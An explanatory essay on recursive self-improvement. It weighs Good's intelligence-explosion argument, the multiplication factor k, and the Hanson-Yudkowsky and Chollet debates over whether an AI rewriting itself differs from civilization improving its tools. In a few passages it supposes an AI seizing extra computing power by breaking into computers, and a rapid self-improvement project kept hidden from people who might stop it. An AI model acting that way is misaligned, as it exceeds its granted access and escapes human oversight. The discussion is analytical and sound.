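# Improving Tools and Improving the Mind: Is an AI That Rewrites Itself Different from a Civilization That Builds Better Tools?

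## The two kinds of improvement and the parts of an AI system

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves itself in ways that make it better at improving itself further. Writers on artificial intelligence have discussed the idea since the 1950s, because a machine that could redesign its own thinking might become more capable very quickly. An intelligence explosion is the extreme case, in which machines that design better machines soon far surpass human ability. Few people doubt that engineers use AI systems to build better ones. The dispute is over whether an AI that changes its own workings would start a new kind of process or continue the one by which people have always used tools to make better tools.

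People have long used tools to make better tools. Toolmakers shaped stone with other stones, lathes cut the screws for more accurate lathes, and engineers now design computer chips on computers. The economist Robin Hanson described this pattern in 2008, in a blog debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that became *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In his terms, tools of type A "aid" tools of type B if people use A when they improve B. The aiding can run in a circle, so that A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. When the circle is short and the aid is strong, a whole set of tools can improve together in a burst, though such bursts usually end quickly. Hanson counts at most three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

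Some of these tools help people think. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) listed examples from over two thousand years, including Aristotle's logic, the theory of probability and the calculating machines of Pascal and Leibniz. Engineers today rely on calculations that no human could do by hand. *When Machines Improve Machines*, an essay that uses the chipmaker Intel as its example, describes the result as continued growth and "hardly an abrupt intelligence explosion". People have long used tools for thinking to make better ones, so the question is why AI should behave any differently.

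### Good's argument

I. J. Good told an audience at IBM that once somebody had designed a good enough machine, perhaps at a cost of $100 million, people could set it to designing an even better one, and an "explosion" would then "clearly" occur. He expected only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones.

Good's 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", gave the argument the form people still quote, as Yudkowsky (2013) does in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would surpass people at it. If people managed to design this machine, a better designer should manage to design a better one. That successor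 would be a better designer again, and the step repeats. Good left the repetition implicit, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out, although one round would give only a somewhat better machine. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the argument contains no sizes. Every machine in the series can be better than the one before while the series as a whole gets nowhere much, if the gains shrink fast enough. Yudkowsky makes this point with a number from nuclear engineering, the multiplication factor k. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. Here it is the average amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement sets off. If k stays below 1, an initial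 gain of one unit adds up to

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

If k is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2. If k is 0.9, the total approaches 10, which would be valuable, but the gains still shrink toward zero. The total grows without limit only if k is at least 1.

Chess programs show diminishing returns, with extra computing power adding less and less playing strength. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy considers what would happen if machine design worked the same way. If intelligence grew at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level, it would grow roughly as T log T over time T, barely faster than a straight line. The post presents such diminishing returns in machine design as very plausible, though it grants that nobody can know for sure. Yudkowsky expects much larger returns, but he too treats their size as an open problem.

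This arithmetic is the same for a lathe as for a mind, so anyone who thinks AI is a special case needs a further argument about which part of the system is improved.

### A better telescope and a better astronomer

An optimizer is whatever does the searching and designing, such as natural selection, a human brain or an AI. The object level consists of the things the optimizer produces and the problems it solves. For an astronomer, the brain is the optimizer, and her telescopes, star charts and questions about orbits belong to the object level.

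An astronomer with a better telescope sees fainter stars, but she reasons about them with the same memory and at the same speed as before. This is tool improvement, in which a mind gets better things to use but its own workings stay the same. If somebody could give her a better brain, she would get more out of the old telescope and would probably design a better new one. If she took up neuroscience, she might also find the next improvement to her brain sooner than she would have with her old one. This is optimizer improvement, a change in the workings of whatever makes the improvements. Neither kind of improvement is larger by definition, and a great telescope may well do more for astronomy than a slightly better memory.

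Good described a version of this distinction in his 1959 lecture. In his account, an organization with an aim and a procedure for reaching it learns if it uses experience to change the procedure in ways that tend to improve it. The method it uses to make those changes is itself a procedure, which Good called "type II", and improving that method is type II learning. A student who gets better at studying, and not just at Latin, is doing some type II learning. People can do this to some extent, so the astronomer's case is less clear-cut than it looks. Learning statistics changes how she reasons, even though her neurons work as they always did.

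Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, requires that recursively self-improving software "gets better at getting better". A program that buys more memory chips runs better but does not meet this standard; it would have to engineer a faster type of memory. Even a program that works on itself may soon stop improving. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and then processes its own code. It might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. So optimizer improvement, like tool improvement, can have a k well below 1.

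Writers also disagree about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Human scientists now build AI with the help of constantly improving software. Yampolskiy calls this "indirect" recursive improvement at most, since the scientists themselves are not enhanced. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains fizzle out. So two people can agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun there.

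"Improving itself" can mean several things for a robot that keeps missing the same grasp. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the possible repairs. An expert can correct the controller that moves the arm. New contact data can correct the robot's model of what happens when the gripper touches something. The robot can also save a recovery that once worked and reuse it. These repairs all improve what the robot does. Changing which practice attempts it collects, and how it judges them, improves how it learns. For the improvement to be recursive, lessons from past repairs must also make the next revision of the learning procedure better, and the component that makes the revisions must help produce its own next improvement. Luo and colleagues find robot studies that show better behavior and better learning procedures, but none that isolates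 a gain from recursion.

### What an AI system consists of

Most leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of many simple calculating units connected in layers. Each connection has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights. It runs examples through the network, measures the errors in its output and adjusts the weights to reduce them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, training a leading model takes billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. Researchers choose the network's design before training. Most now use the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism helps the network identify the most relevant parts of its input, such as particular words in a sentence.

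Developers then train the network further on selected examples, or by rewarding good answers and penalizing bad ones. After that, the weights usually stay fixed while people use the system, although some experimental methods keep adjusting them. The scaffold, which many engineers call the harness, is ordinary software around the network that supplies prompts, memory, tools and repeated attempts. A network that receives one question and returns one answer is a bare model. It becomes an agent when it runs in a loop where it can search the web, run code and read its own notes.

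| Part | How it changes | Mind or tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Engineers design new ones and factories make them; developers also buy more | Usually a tool, though chips set the speed of thought |
| Training data | People and programs collect and filter examples; AI models generate some | Closest to books and schooling |
| Training algorithm | Researchers write new code and train again | Mind, if the ability to learn counts as part of it |
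| Network design | Researchers, or search programs, choose a new layout and train it | Mind; the nearest thing to brain anatomy |
| Weights | More training | Mind, on almost any view |
| Scaffold | A programmer, or the AI itself, edits text and code | Disputed |

Changes to these parts take effect at very different speeds. A new scaffold takes effect the next time the program runs. A better training algorithm has no effect until somebody uses it to train an existing model further or to train a new one. Better chips may not be available until a factory can make them. An AI that "rewrites itself" could be making any of these changes, which have quite different consequences for its next improvement.

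AI has already contributed to several of them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists a 2016 system that found better algorithms for training neural networks and a 2022 system that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a network's running time. It also lists recent systems that write code and run experiments for new AI. But finding a faster way to multiply matrices does not in itself make a system better at searching. The method is an object-level product, like a telescope, until somebody builds it into the software that the system or its successor runs on.

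The part that does the improving also often stays the same, as in neural architecture search, where a program tries out network designs. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) classes this as "weak" self-improvement, with returns that inevitably diminish, because it works within a fixed framework. The measure of success usually stays fixed too. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reviewed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, nearly all of which study improvement against a fixed, external evaluator (the test or judge that decides what counts as better). Sorted by what the system improves, 393 papers fall under behavior during use, 340 under training, 318 under the evaluator and 139 under the research process itself, with the rest on theory and safety. The corpus leaves out whatever the leading laboratories do not publish, so it represents the open literature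 better than it represents the most advanced work.

The scaffold is the easiest part for an AI to rewrite because it consists of text and code that the AI can read. Coding agents can typically rewrite their scaffold while leaving their weights unchanged, and *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that fixed weights plausibly limit what such rewriting can ultimately achieve. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that changes both its scaffold and its weights. A new model can also make part of a scaffold unnecessary. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could hold at once, so engineers added resets to the scaffold. When they later tried Claude Opus 4.5, it no longer had this habit, and the resets were unnecessary.

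Engineers draw the boundary of an AI system's mind in different places. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent as a model "brain" that uses tools for memory, web browsing and other work. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* counts Claude and its harness together as the "brain", and calls the tools and the workspaces where code runs the "hands". An agent that rewrites its harness is therefore improving its equipment by the Safety Report's description, but it is improving part of its brain by Anthropic's. Both descriptions are working metaphors, and Anthropic drew its line so that engineers could replace one component without disturbing the others.

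Yudkowsky holds that an AI rewriting its own mind would create a new kind of feedback loop, because farming, science and computers all brought gains while human brains stayed the same. Hanson, the AI researcher François Chollet and others think such an AI would continue the old loop of civilization building better tools. Chollet writes that "we are our tools" in an essay against the intelligence explosion, quoted in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*.

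## The argument that rewriting the mind is new, and the skeptics' answer

Yudkowsky's case rests on the mind being the one part of human progress that people have never been able to redesign. He set it out in a 2008 essay, *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, which treats natural selection and human thought as two examples of the same activity, finding very rare arrangements among a very large number of possibilities. For example, almost no arrangement of a car's parts will move, yet engineers routinely find one that does.

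### The protected level

Natural selection produced cats through a procedure (mutate, recombine, reproduce) that is far simpler than a cat and that cats do nothing to change. Evolution does build on its own results, since each new adaptation makes others possible, but the procedure stays the same. Yudkowsky calls this unchanging part the protected level. He allows a few exceptions, namely cells, DNA and sex, which all changed how selection works. He notes that biologists organize whole histories of life around them.

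Yudkowsky sees the same structure in human progress. Each scientific discovery makes others easier, but scientists have the same prefrontal cortex, temporal cortex and cerebellum as the first farmers. In his account, the brain is a "protected interpreter" that runs in the background while everything above it changes. He compares this to someone leaping from island to island. Good islands tend to lie near better ones, so the traveler keeps reaching better islands, but uses the same legs for every leap.

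An obvious objection is that writing and science change how people think. Yudkowsky agrees, and accepts that they shaped history, but he considers their effect on the brain "comparatively shallow". Whoever first worked out Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability based on evidence, did not start reasoning by it as a result. No course in clear thinking turns an average student into Einstein. The advice to test ideas by experiment helped people greatly but would do nothing for a chimpanzee, because it works only on a brain that can already use it.

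An AI that could redesign itself down to its machine code would lack this kind of protected level. The laws of physics, at least, would stay fixed, but the AI could redesign everything that did the searching and designing. Yudkowsky regards this as a break with all of history since the first molecule that copied itself.

He qualifies the claim. A weak AI with full access to its own code would make no progress, much like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its brain. He also calls the comparison with evolution and history "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions. The protected level can also change gradually. In the version that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted in their debate, he imagines a series of drugs that each add five IQ points. He could believe that the economy would then double every seven years or so, which would be remarkable but not an explosion.

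### Does a fixed part matter?

Eric Baum, who wrote *What Is Thought?*, had already challenged an earlier form of the argument. Yudkowsky had called evolution and human culture "weakly" self-improving, because a roughly constant process works on a growing stock of genes or knowledge. In a "strongly" self-improving mind, improvements would also make the improving process more intelligent. Baum could see no real distinction. He suggested that the top level of an intelligent system may be a small piece of fixed code that contains almost no knowledge, like an auctioneer who compares bids and takes the highest. Engineers could get just as powerful a system by improving only the bidders. Baum also thought that culture deeply shapes how people think. For example, people may have built up their understanding of other minds partly by passing on bedtime stories.

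In the mailing-list message *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, Yudkowsky (2006) replied that it makes little difference which layer contributes most, since an AI could apply its whole intelligence to any of them. Culture does not let people do the same, because nobody can get faster neurons or a brain a hundred times larger by thinking. He wrote, "The further down you reach, the more power."

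Baum's auctioneer shows that an AI could have a fixed part at the top and still improve a great deal. How much it can improve depends on how much of the searching and designing happens in the parts it can change. Nearly all the research that Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed uses fixed evaluators, which are much like the auctioneer. An evaluator selects designs but doesn't create them, so it need not slow down their creation. But it also determines what the system gets better at, so a system with a poor evaluator can steadily improve at the wrong thing.

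### Five levels and a better memory

In December 2008 Yudkowsky divided the work behind any solved problem into five levels, whose boundaries he called semi-arbitrary. Changes near the top matter more because the lower levels depend on the higher ones.

| Level | A person building a bridge | An advanced AI writing a chess program |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive: whatever builds the mind | Natural selection, which produced the brain | The AI's human programmers |
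| Cognitive: the hidden workings of thought | Brain circuits such as the visual cortex | The AI's own algorithms, including the one for memory |
| Metaknowledge: knowing how to find things out | Science and mathematics | Methods for solving programming problems |
| Knowledge | How gravity works; how much weight steel can bear | How to search through possible moves |
| Object: the problem at hand | The bridge | The chess program |

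Yudkowsky thinks people badly underrate the cognitive level because they cannot observe it. They know what they see but not how the visual cortex produces it, and they cannot trace a good or bad day's work to the way their brains store memories. So they credit their achievements to the knowledge and methods they can observe.

When the AI in the table finishes its chess program, it is the same AI as before. Yudkowsky then supposes that somebody asks it for a better way to store and retrieve memories than algorithm X. The AI applies what it knows, as it would in any object-level job, and produces a new algorithm, X+1. But the AI uses X for its own memory, so it can install X+1 in itself. When it does, it has done to its own mind what its programmers used to do, and the top and bottom levels have become one. It will then look for its next improvement with the better memory.

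A human engineer who invents a better database does not improve her own memory. The example does show a loop that her case lacks, but not that the loop helps much. X+1 might store more but take longer to find anything, so the AI needs some way to tell whether X+1 is better overall. If poor memory was not limiting the AI's progress, X+2 will not arrive any sooner. The example also assumes that memory is a separate piece of code, which is true of the notes an agent keeps in files. But much of what a neural network remembers is spread through its weights, and changing how it stores that knowledge would probably require retraining.

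### Hanson on recursion and cities

In comments on Yudkowsky's posts, which the book includes, Hanson replied that many important innovations let people change something they had previously had to accept as it was. Farming, for example, let people deliberately improve plants and animals. Each new thing people can change gives them new ways to improve everything else. Hanson asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to "our mental architecture" instead of applying it to all of these innovations.

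Yudkowsky answered that farming, which fed more inventors, differs from an AI editing its own source code, and that people must accept this before they can argue about whether the two would behave alike. Hanson said that almost anything new can be described as unprecedented or as another case of something familiar, depending on which features one picks out, so the issue is which features matter for growth. This seems right, and it means that neither side can settle the dispute by its choice of words.

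Hanson's objection about ability is stronger. An AI that can change any part of itself may not know how to make useful changes. A person with a scalpel and a complete map of her own brain would have the same problem. Yudkowsky had already made this point about weak AIs, but Hanson's objection applies to strong ones too, because a more capable mind may also be harder to improve.

In 2010 Hanson compared minds to cities. One estimate put the value of the land in and around New York, without the buildings, at $5.5 trillion in 2002 and $28 trillion in 2006. The land is worth so much because the city's organization brings together people who want to deal with one another. Yet the layout dates largely from the age of horses and typewriters, and nobody deeply understands why it works. If some brilliant people discovered a mathematical theory of cities, they could build a far better city, earn trillions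 from it, spend the money on improving the theory, and then build an even better city.

Nobody worries about such a "city-ularity". Hanson argued that cities work well because people have got many interdependent details right, so anyone who starts from scratch has to be very sure which changes are good ideas. He thought minds also have too many interdependent parts for anyone to manage a vast redesign, so they, like cities, improve best gradually.

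The analogy is a good argument against a single insight that transforms a mind overnight, but a weaker one against many small improvements made quickly. An AI can copy its scaffold, change the copy, test it and discard it if it fails, all within minutes. Nobody can do this with New York and its subway lines. The same experiment on the AI's weights may take weeks of training, so the comparison with a city is more accurate there.

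### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet, who created the neural network software Keras, published "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" on 27 November 2017. Nine days later, Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked. He tried to show only that Chollet's arguments failed to rule out an explosion, not that one would happen.

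Chollet began with the claim that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that "all possible problems" consists mostly of worlds without any pattern, and that nobody lives in one. His illustration was an old rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of heads of

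(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

The rule puts the chance of heads at one half before any tosses, and at about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. It starts with no information about the particular coin, and it soon does well with almost any bias. A person is more general still. If she sees heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, she will spot the cycle, while the rule will only settle on a one-third chance of heads. So some minds are more general than others in the world as it is, and the theorem sets no limit anywhere near the human level. Yudkowsky clearly has the stronger argument on this point. Chollet's supporting example, that the AIs of the day were each confined to one narrow task, is also badly out of date.

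Chollet had a stronger argument when he said that minds need surroundings to develop in. Children who grow up in the wild never fully acquire language. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," he wrote, and a superhuman AI brain in a human body would likewise achieve little more than a clever person. Improving the brain alone would be like speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory. Yudkowsky agreed that any mind needs some experience but denied that it must need a lot or take long to get it. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without any human games to study. After three days of playing against itself, it was far stronger than any person.

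Go is a favorable case, because a computer can play millions of games quickly and use the rules to determine who won. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between Go and the broader problems that people solve, and he may be right about mathematics and much of programming. But an AI that needs results from a chip factory or a biology laboratory has to wait for them, however intelligent it is. Chollet is therefore right that some improvements can come only so fast, though his argument does not show that improvement must be slow everywhere.

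Chollet also argued that if the brain were what counted, people with extraordinary IQs would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world, which they do not. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains have nearly the same design, and that no genius ever had a brain a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's. By Chollet's reasoning, one could look at the cleverest chimpanzee and conclude that no human would ever reach the Moon. Yudkowsky's reply refutes this argument, but it leaves open how much a mind beyond the human range could do.

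Chollet's case centered on civilization, which he saw as already being the self-improving system. He argued that no individual could build a superhuman AI, and that billions of people would build it together over generations, using books, computers and mathematics. That AI could not then build one greater than itself, he wrote, "no more than any of us can," and better brains would join civilization as one more useful technology. Yudkowsky answered with the 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who chose their moves together online, guided by four strong players. Yudkowsky said people combine their brains badly because they can only talk to one another, while an AI could have a larger and faster brain with direct connections to its tools.

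The chess match is weak evidence. Chess rewards a single consistent plan and needs no supplies, and Kasparov had learned the game from centuries of other people's play. But Chollet gave no reason why an AI should be as limited as one person. He inferred that no AI could do the job alone from the fact that no human can, when the dispute was about whether an AI could.

Chollet also held that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky responded with a thought experiment in which AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that progress might speed up fifty times, whereas computers a thousand times faster would speed it up five times at most. These are only guesses, but it is hard to believe that the faster researchers would make no difference. By Yudkowsky's own figures,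 though, other obstacles would eliminate 95% of the gain.

Finally, Chollet pointed to self-improving systems that already exist. Robot factories build better robots, empires use what they conquer to conquer more, and investors reinvest their profits. He wrote that none of these systems explodes, because bottlenecks and opposition always appear. Science, he argued, had also advanced linearly. Physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before, and mathematics was moving no faster than in 1920. He even claimed that no complex system in the real world keeps growing by a constant factor.

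Yudkowsky countered that the world economy does exactly that. This answers the sweeping claim about complex systems, but it is less convincing about science, because an economy can grow by making more copies of what people already know how to make. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2008, when he told Hanson that he was trying to measure the spread of better designs and not "production or growth rates". He broadly agreed with Chollet that recent scientific progress had been linear. He blamed human bureaucracies, which he did not expect to hinder a single unified AI, but he gave no evidence that they were the cause.

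### Different, stronger and fast

Even if the loop is different in kind, it may not be stronger than the old ones, and a strong loop may still be slow. Hanson accepted the difference, writing in 2013 that AIs able to redesign minds on purpose "would be a new factor in the world" and might therefore be better at improving themselves. Chollet denied the difference, arguing that better brains would affect the loop "no more than any previous intelligence-enhancing technology". The memory example counts against his claim, because the new algorithm changes the mind that invented it.

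Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about how strong the effect of rewriting the mind would be. Hanson said that a growing economy always has dozens of factors that speed one another up, and that together they usually produce ordinary steady growth. One more factor would have to be unusually powerful to change this, and he thought the history of growth made that unlikely. Yudkowsky argued that this factor would be unusually powerful because the human mind is poorly designed. Scientists chase false leads and cling to silly ideas, and he reckoned that removing such waste would make the thinking part of research at least a thousand times faster. Hanson replied that noticing such flaws does not teach anyone how to build a mind, just as noticing that a car's bumper is too heavy does not teach anyone how to build a car.

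Hanson's reply is fair, and the protected-level argument cannot refute it. That argument identifies a new place to make improvements, but not how large they will be or how soon they will run out. Yudkowsky himself expected an AI working on its own design either to stall quickly or to improve very rapidly, and thought anything in between was unlikely.

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote of an AI's rise taking "weeks or hours", but he later said that a rise lasting two years would serve his argument just as well. A processor running at two billion cycles per second completes about 10¹⁵ steps in a week, 10¹⁷ in two years and 10¹⁹ in a century. He considered this a narrow range for a computer, so he saw no reason why an AI's progress should suit human schedules. But this counts only steps of calculation, and a redesign may have to wait for something else. If each new version of an AI needs a month of training,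 not even one can be finished in a week, and only about 24 can be finished in two years.

Whether the process took a week or two years would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted to stop it. Hanson observed that if people noticed such an AI after the first year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but not unheard of.

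## How cascades, cycles, insight and recursion speed up improvement

Yudkowsky expected an AI that rewrote itself to either stall or race ahead, because of how one improvement leads to others. He described several ways this can happen in a series of blog posts in late 2008, beginning with *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. Cascades, cycles and insights have all sped up human progress without any change to the brain, so they already occur when people improve their tools. Only recursion, in which an optimizer redesigns its own thinking, would be new.

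### Cascades

In a cascade, one innovation makes other innovations easier. Yudkowsky's example is farming. Farmers stayed in one place, so they traded with the same people repeatedly and kept records of debts, and those records led to writing. They also grew more food than they ate, which supported cities and people who could spend their lives on one subject. Yudkowsky suspected that going from a hundred farmers who sometimes wondered about a question to one person who studied it full-time was a bigger step than going from one curious hunter-gatherer to the hundred farmers.

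Progress in a cascade is uneven, even when effort is constant. Yudkowsky compares it to falling up the stairs, where each step makes the next more likely. Because every step differs from the last, a cascade's path is very hard to predict, though it is easy to tell a story about it afterwards. Hanson doubted one such story. He thought it implausible that writing was the main cause of the faster growth that came with farming. Specialization seemed more promising to him, but he still found it hard to see as the cause. Another commenter pointed out that nomads, who had few specialists, contributed riding, saddles and stirrups.

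### Cycles and the first nuclear reactor

A cycle is a repeatable process whose output becomes its next input. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from layers of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms, which release more neutrons. Fermi had calculated that the multiplication factor k, the average number of further splits each split causes, would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers.

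On 2 December 1942, with 57 layers in place, the team pulled out the last control rod a little at a time. The rod was a strip of wood covered with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. After each pull the radiation rose and then leveled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the radiation would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for the 28 minutes he let the reactor run. Those 14 doublings increased the radiation about 16,000-fold.

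At that point k was 1.0006. If it had been 0.9994, each neutron would have led to about 1,700 neutrons in total before the chain died out. So a cycle can behave very regularly and still have a sharp threshold, and it would have been badly wrong to assume that 57 layers would act much like 56.

Alan Turing had applied the same idea to minds in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought most minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply, but that in a few minds a single idea can grow into a whole theory. He asked whether anyone could build a machine like that.

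Cycles are common in ordinary economies. Hanson's circles of tools that aid one another are one example, and a business reinvesting its profits is another.

### Insight

An insight is abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Before calculus, mathematicians had separate tricks for finding the areas and slopes of particular curves. Calculus gave them a general method, which also worked for the orbits of planets and the paths of cannonballs. Farming only made writing more likely, whereas people can apply calculus directly to problems its inventors never considered.

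Yudkowsky imagines creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, and later the ability to add 6 to odd numbers. Eventually they have so many special cases that general addition would no longer help them survive, so they never evolve it. A person who understands addition needs none of them. Evolution's nearest equivalent to an insight may be the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, which could make a far wider range of proteins than cells were making when it first evolved.

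Insights produce sudden jumps, followed by slower work as people apply them. One insight often leads to another, but insights don't form a cycle. For example, Newton could not repeat his original steps and get a calculus twice as powerful.

Yudkowsky expected a jump of this kind when an AI could do AI theory, by which he meant that it could rewrite a standard AI textbook and not just its own code. One commenter replied that if an explosion required that ability, people might have years or decades of warning.

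### Recursion and the compiler that speeds itself up

The AI that invents a better memory and installs it in itself is an example of recursion. But doing this once is not enough for sustained growth, as Yudkowsky illustrates in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. A friend who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. He has used his earnings to increase his earnings, but if he spends the $500, he will earn $100,500 a year from then on. Suppose instead that he owns $100,000 in bonds paying 5% and reinvests four-fifths of the interest. His bonds will then grow by 4% a year, to about $148,000 after ten years and $711,000 after fifty.

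Like the single bond, a self-optimizing compiler gains only once. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. An optimizing compiler also makes the translated program run faster, without changing what it does. Compilers are programs too, so a programmer can run one on its own code. If she starts with a slow copy of the compiler, it will produce a fast copy. The fast copy does exactly the same job in less time, so when she runs it on the code again, it produces another copy identical to itself.

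Yudkowsky allows for one exception, a compiler that runs out of time before it has tried every possible speedup. A faster copy can try more of them before the deadline. Suppose the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, and that the speedup it finds is proportional to the amount of searching it does. The new copy does 20% more searching, so it finds a speedup of 24% over the original. That copy finds 24.8%, and the next finds 24.96%. Each extra gain is a fifth of the one before, and the total approaches 25%:

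20 + 4 + 0.8 + 0.16 + … = 25

Here k is 0.2. The formula for the total, 1 / (1 − k), takes only a few steps to derive. Let S be everything that one unit of improvement leads to, including itself:

S = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Multiplying both sides by k gives the same series without its first term:

kS = k + k² + k³ + …

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves S − kS = 1, so S = 1 / (1 − k). When k is 0.2, S is 1.25, and 1.25 times the first gain of 20% is 25%.

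| k | Total after 2 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 15.9 | About 138,000 | None |

When k is exactly 1, each improvement sets off one more of the same size, so progress continues indefinitely at a constant rate. It accelerates only when k is above 1. But after two rounds, a process that will stop at 10 looks almost the same as one that will pass 100,000.

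Recursion does not guarantee a high k. The compiler's k is 0.2 even in the favorable case, and EURISKO, a 1980s program that could revise its own rules for making rules, also ran out of improvements.

A high k doesn't require recursion either. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky concedes that human knowledge has grown roughly exponentially, or even faster, while the brain stayed the same. The writer Ted Chiang argued in the *New Yorker* in 2021 that recursive self-improvement happens in civilizations, not individuals, a point that *Until Its Time Comes* largely accepts. The process Chiang describes is a cycle rather than recursion, since the brains doing the work don't change, but it has still produced exponential growth. So exponential growth alone can't support Yudkowsky's case. He argues that if progress is already this fast with a fixed optimizer, it would be odd for it to follow the same curve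 once the optimizer was improving too.

### Whether k stays the same

Yudkowsky grants that a self-improving AI would not grow as smoothly as a reactor, because neutrons are interchangeable but a programmer cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. He suggests that if improvements keep setting off more improvements with enough regularity, you can "blur your eyes a bit" and ask what k is on average.

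An average is a poor predictor of the future if k is falling, and there are good reasons to expect it to fall. In the online discussion *Why AI may not foom*, one participant considers a program that is 25% efficient, meaning that it does four times as much work as it needs to. Its programmers can double its efficiency only twice. They usually get the largest gains from choosing the right general method, and less and less from adjusting the details.

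This argument is sound for a program with a fixed job, such as sorting a list, but an AI can also improve by giving better answers, not just faster ones. A commenter on *Optimization and the Singularity*, the original version of Yudkowsky's essay on the protected level, extended the argument to methods of thinking, arguing that even a crude method is a huge advance on having none, but later refinements only bring it closer to the best possible one.

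Yudkowsky agrees that physics sets limits, but he thinks they may be too far above the human brain to affect his prediction. He dismisses as a fairy tale the idea that a designer would use up the easy gains and then stop. He argues that natural selection kept finding better brains without any foresight, so he sees no reason why an intelligent designer should run out of improvements at or below the human level.

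That is a fair challenge to anyone who puts the ceiling there. But k can fall below 1 long before a system gets near any ceiling, just because the next improvement takes more work to find. *Superintelligence 6*, part of a reading guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives his formula for this:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of work spent improving the system, and recalcitrance is high when a lot of work brings only a small improvement. An AI that becomes a better designer increases the optimization power, but its progress still slows down if the remaining problems get harder even faster.

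The value of k can also rise. Yudkowsky imagines an AI improving so slowly that it will need fifty years to make the changes it has already planned. It then gets 10,000 times as much computing power by renting computers or breaking into them. Even if this makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, each improvement now applies to far more computing and is more likely to lead to another. Adding uranium to a reactor has a similar effect, because each neutron has more chances to hit an atom before it escapes. The AI passes the threshold by getting more chips, which usually counts as improving tools, and the redesign of its mind speeds up as a result.

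### Whether anyone can measure k

Fermi could predict what the 57th layer would do because he had calculated k. Several commenters complained that Yudkowsky told Fermi's story without offering a similar calculation. One thought Hanson, who at least had a model of economic growth, was the one claiming to be in Fermi's position. Another replied that Hanson was only drawing a rough line through a few historical events, while Fermi had described a precise mechanism.

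Yudkowsky argued that economists can measure a production cycle because it repeats, while each discovery happens only once. He had suggested that economists did not study where discoveries come from, but later added a note that they do, under the name "endogenous growth". He still declined to put numbers on an AI's progress, because he expected too many jumps and bottlenecks. A commenter asked how he could then say that an explosion might take a day but not six months. Yudkowsky compared the problem to the asteroid Apophis. People can know that it would hit Earth only if it passed through one small region of space, even if they don't know its exact path. Similarly, he thought, the speeds that seem moderate to people are a small part of the possible range, so an AI would probably improve far more slowly or far faster.

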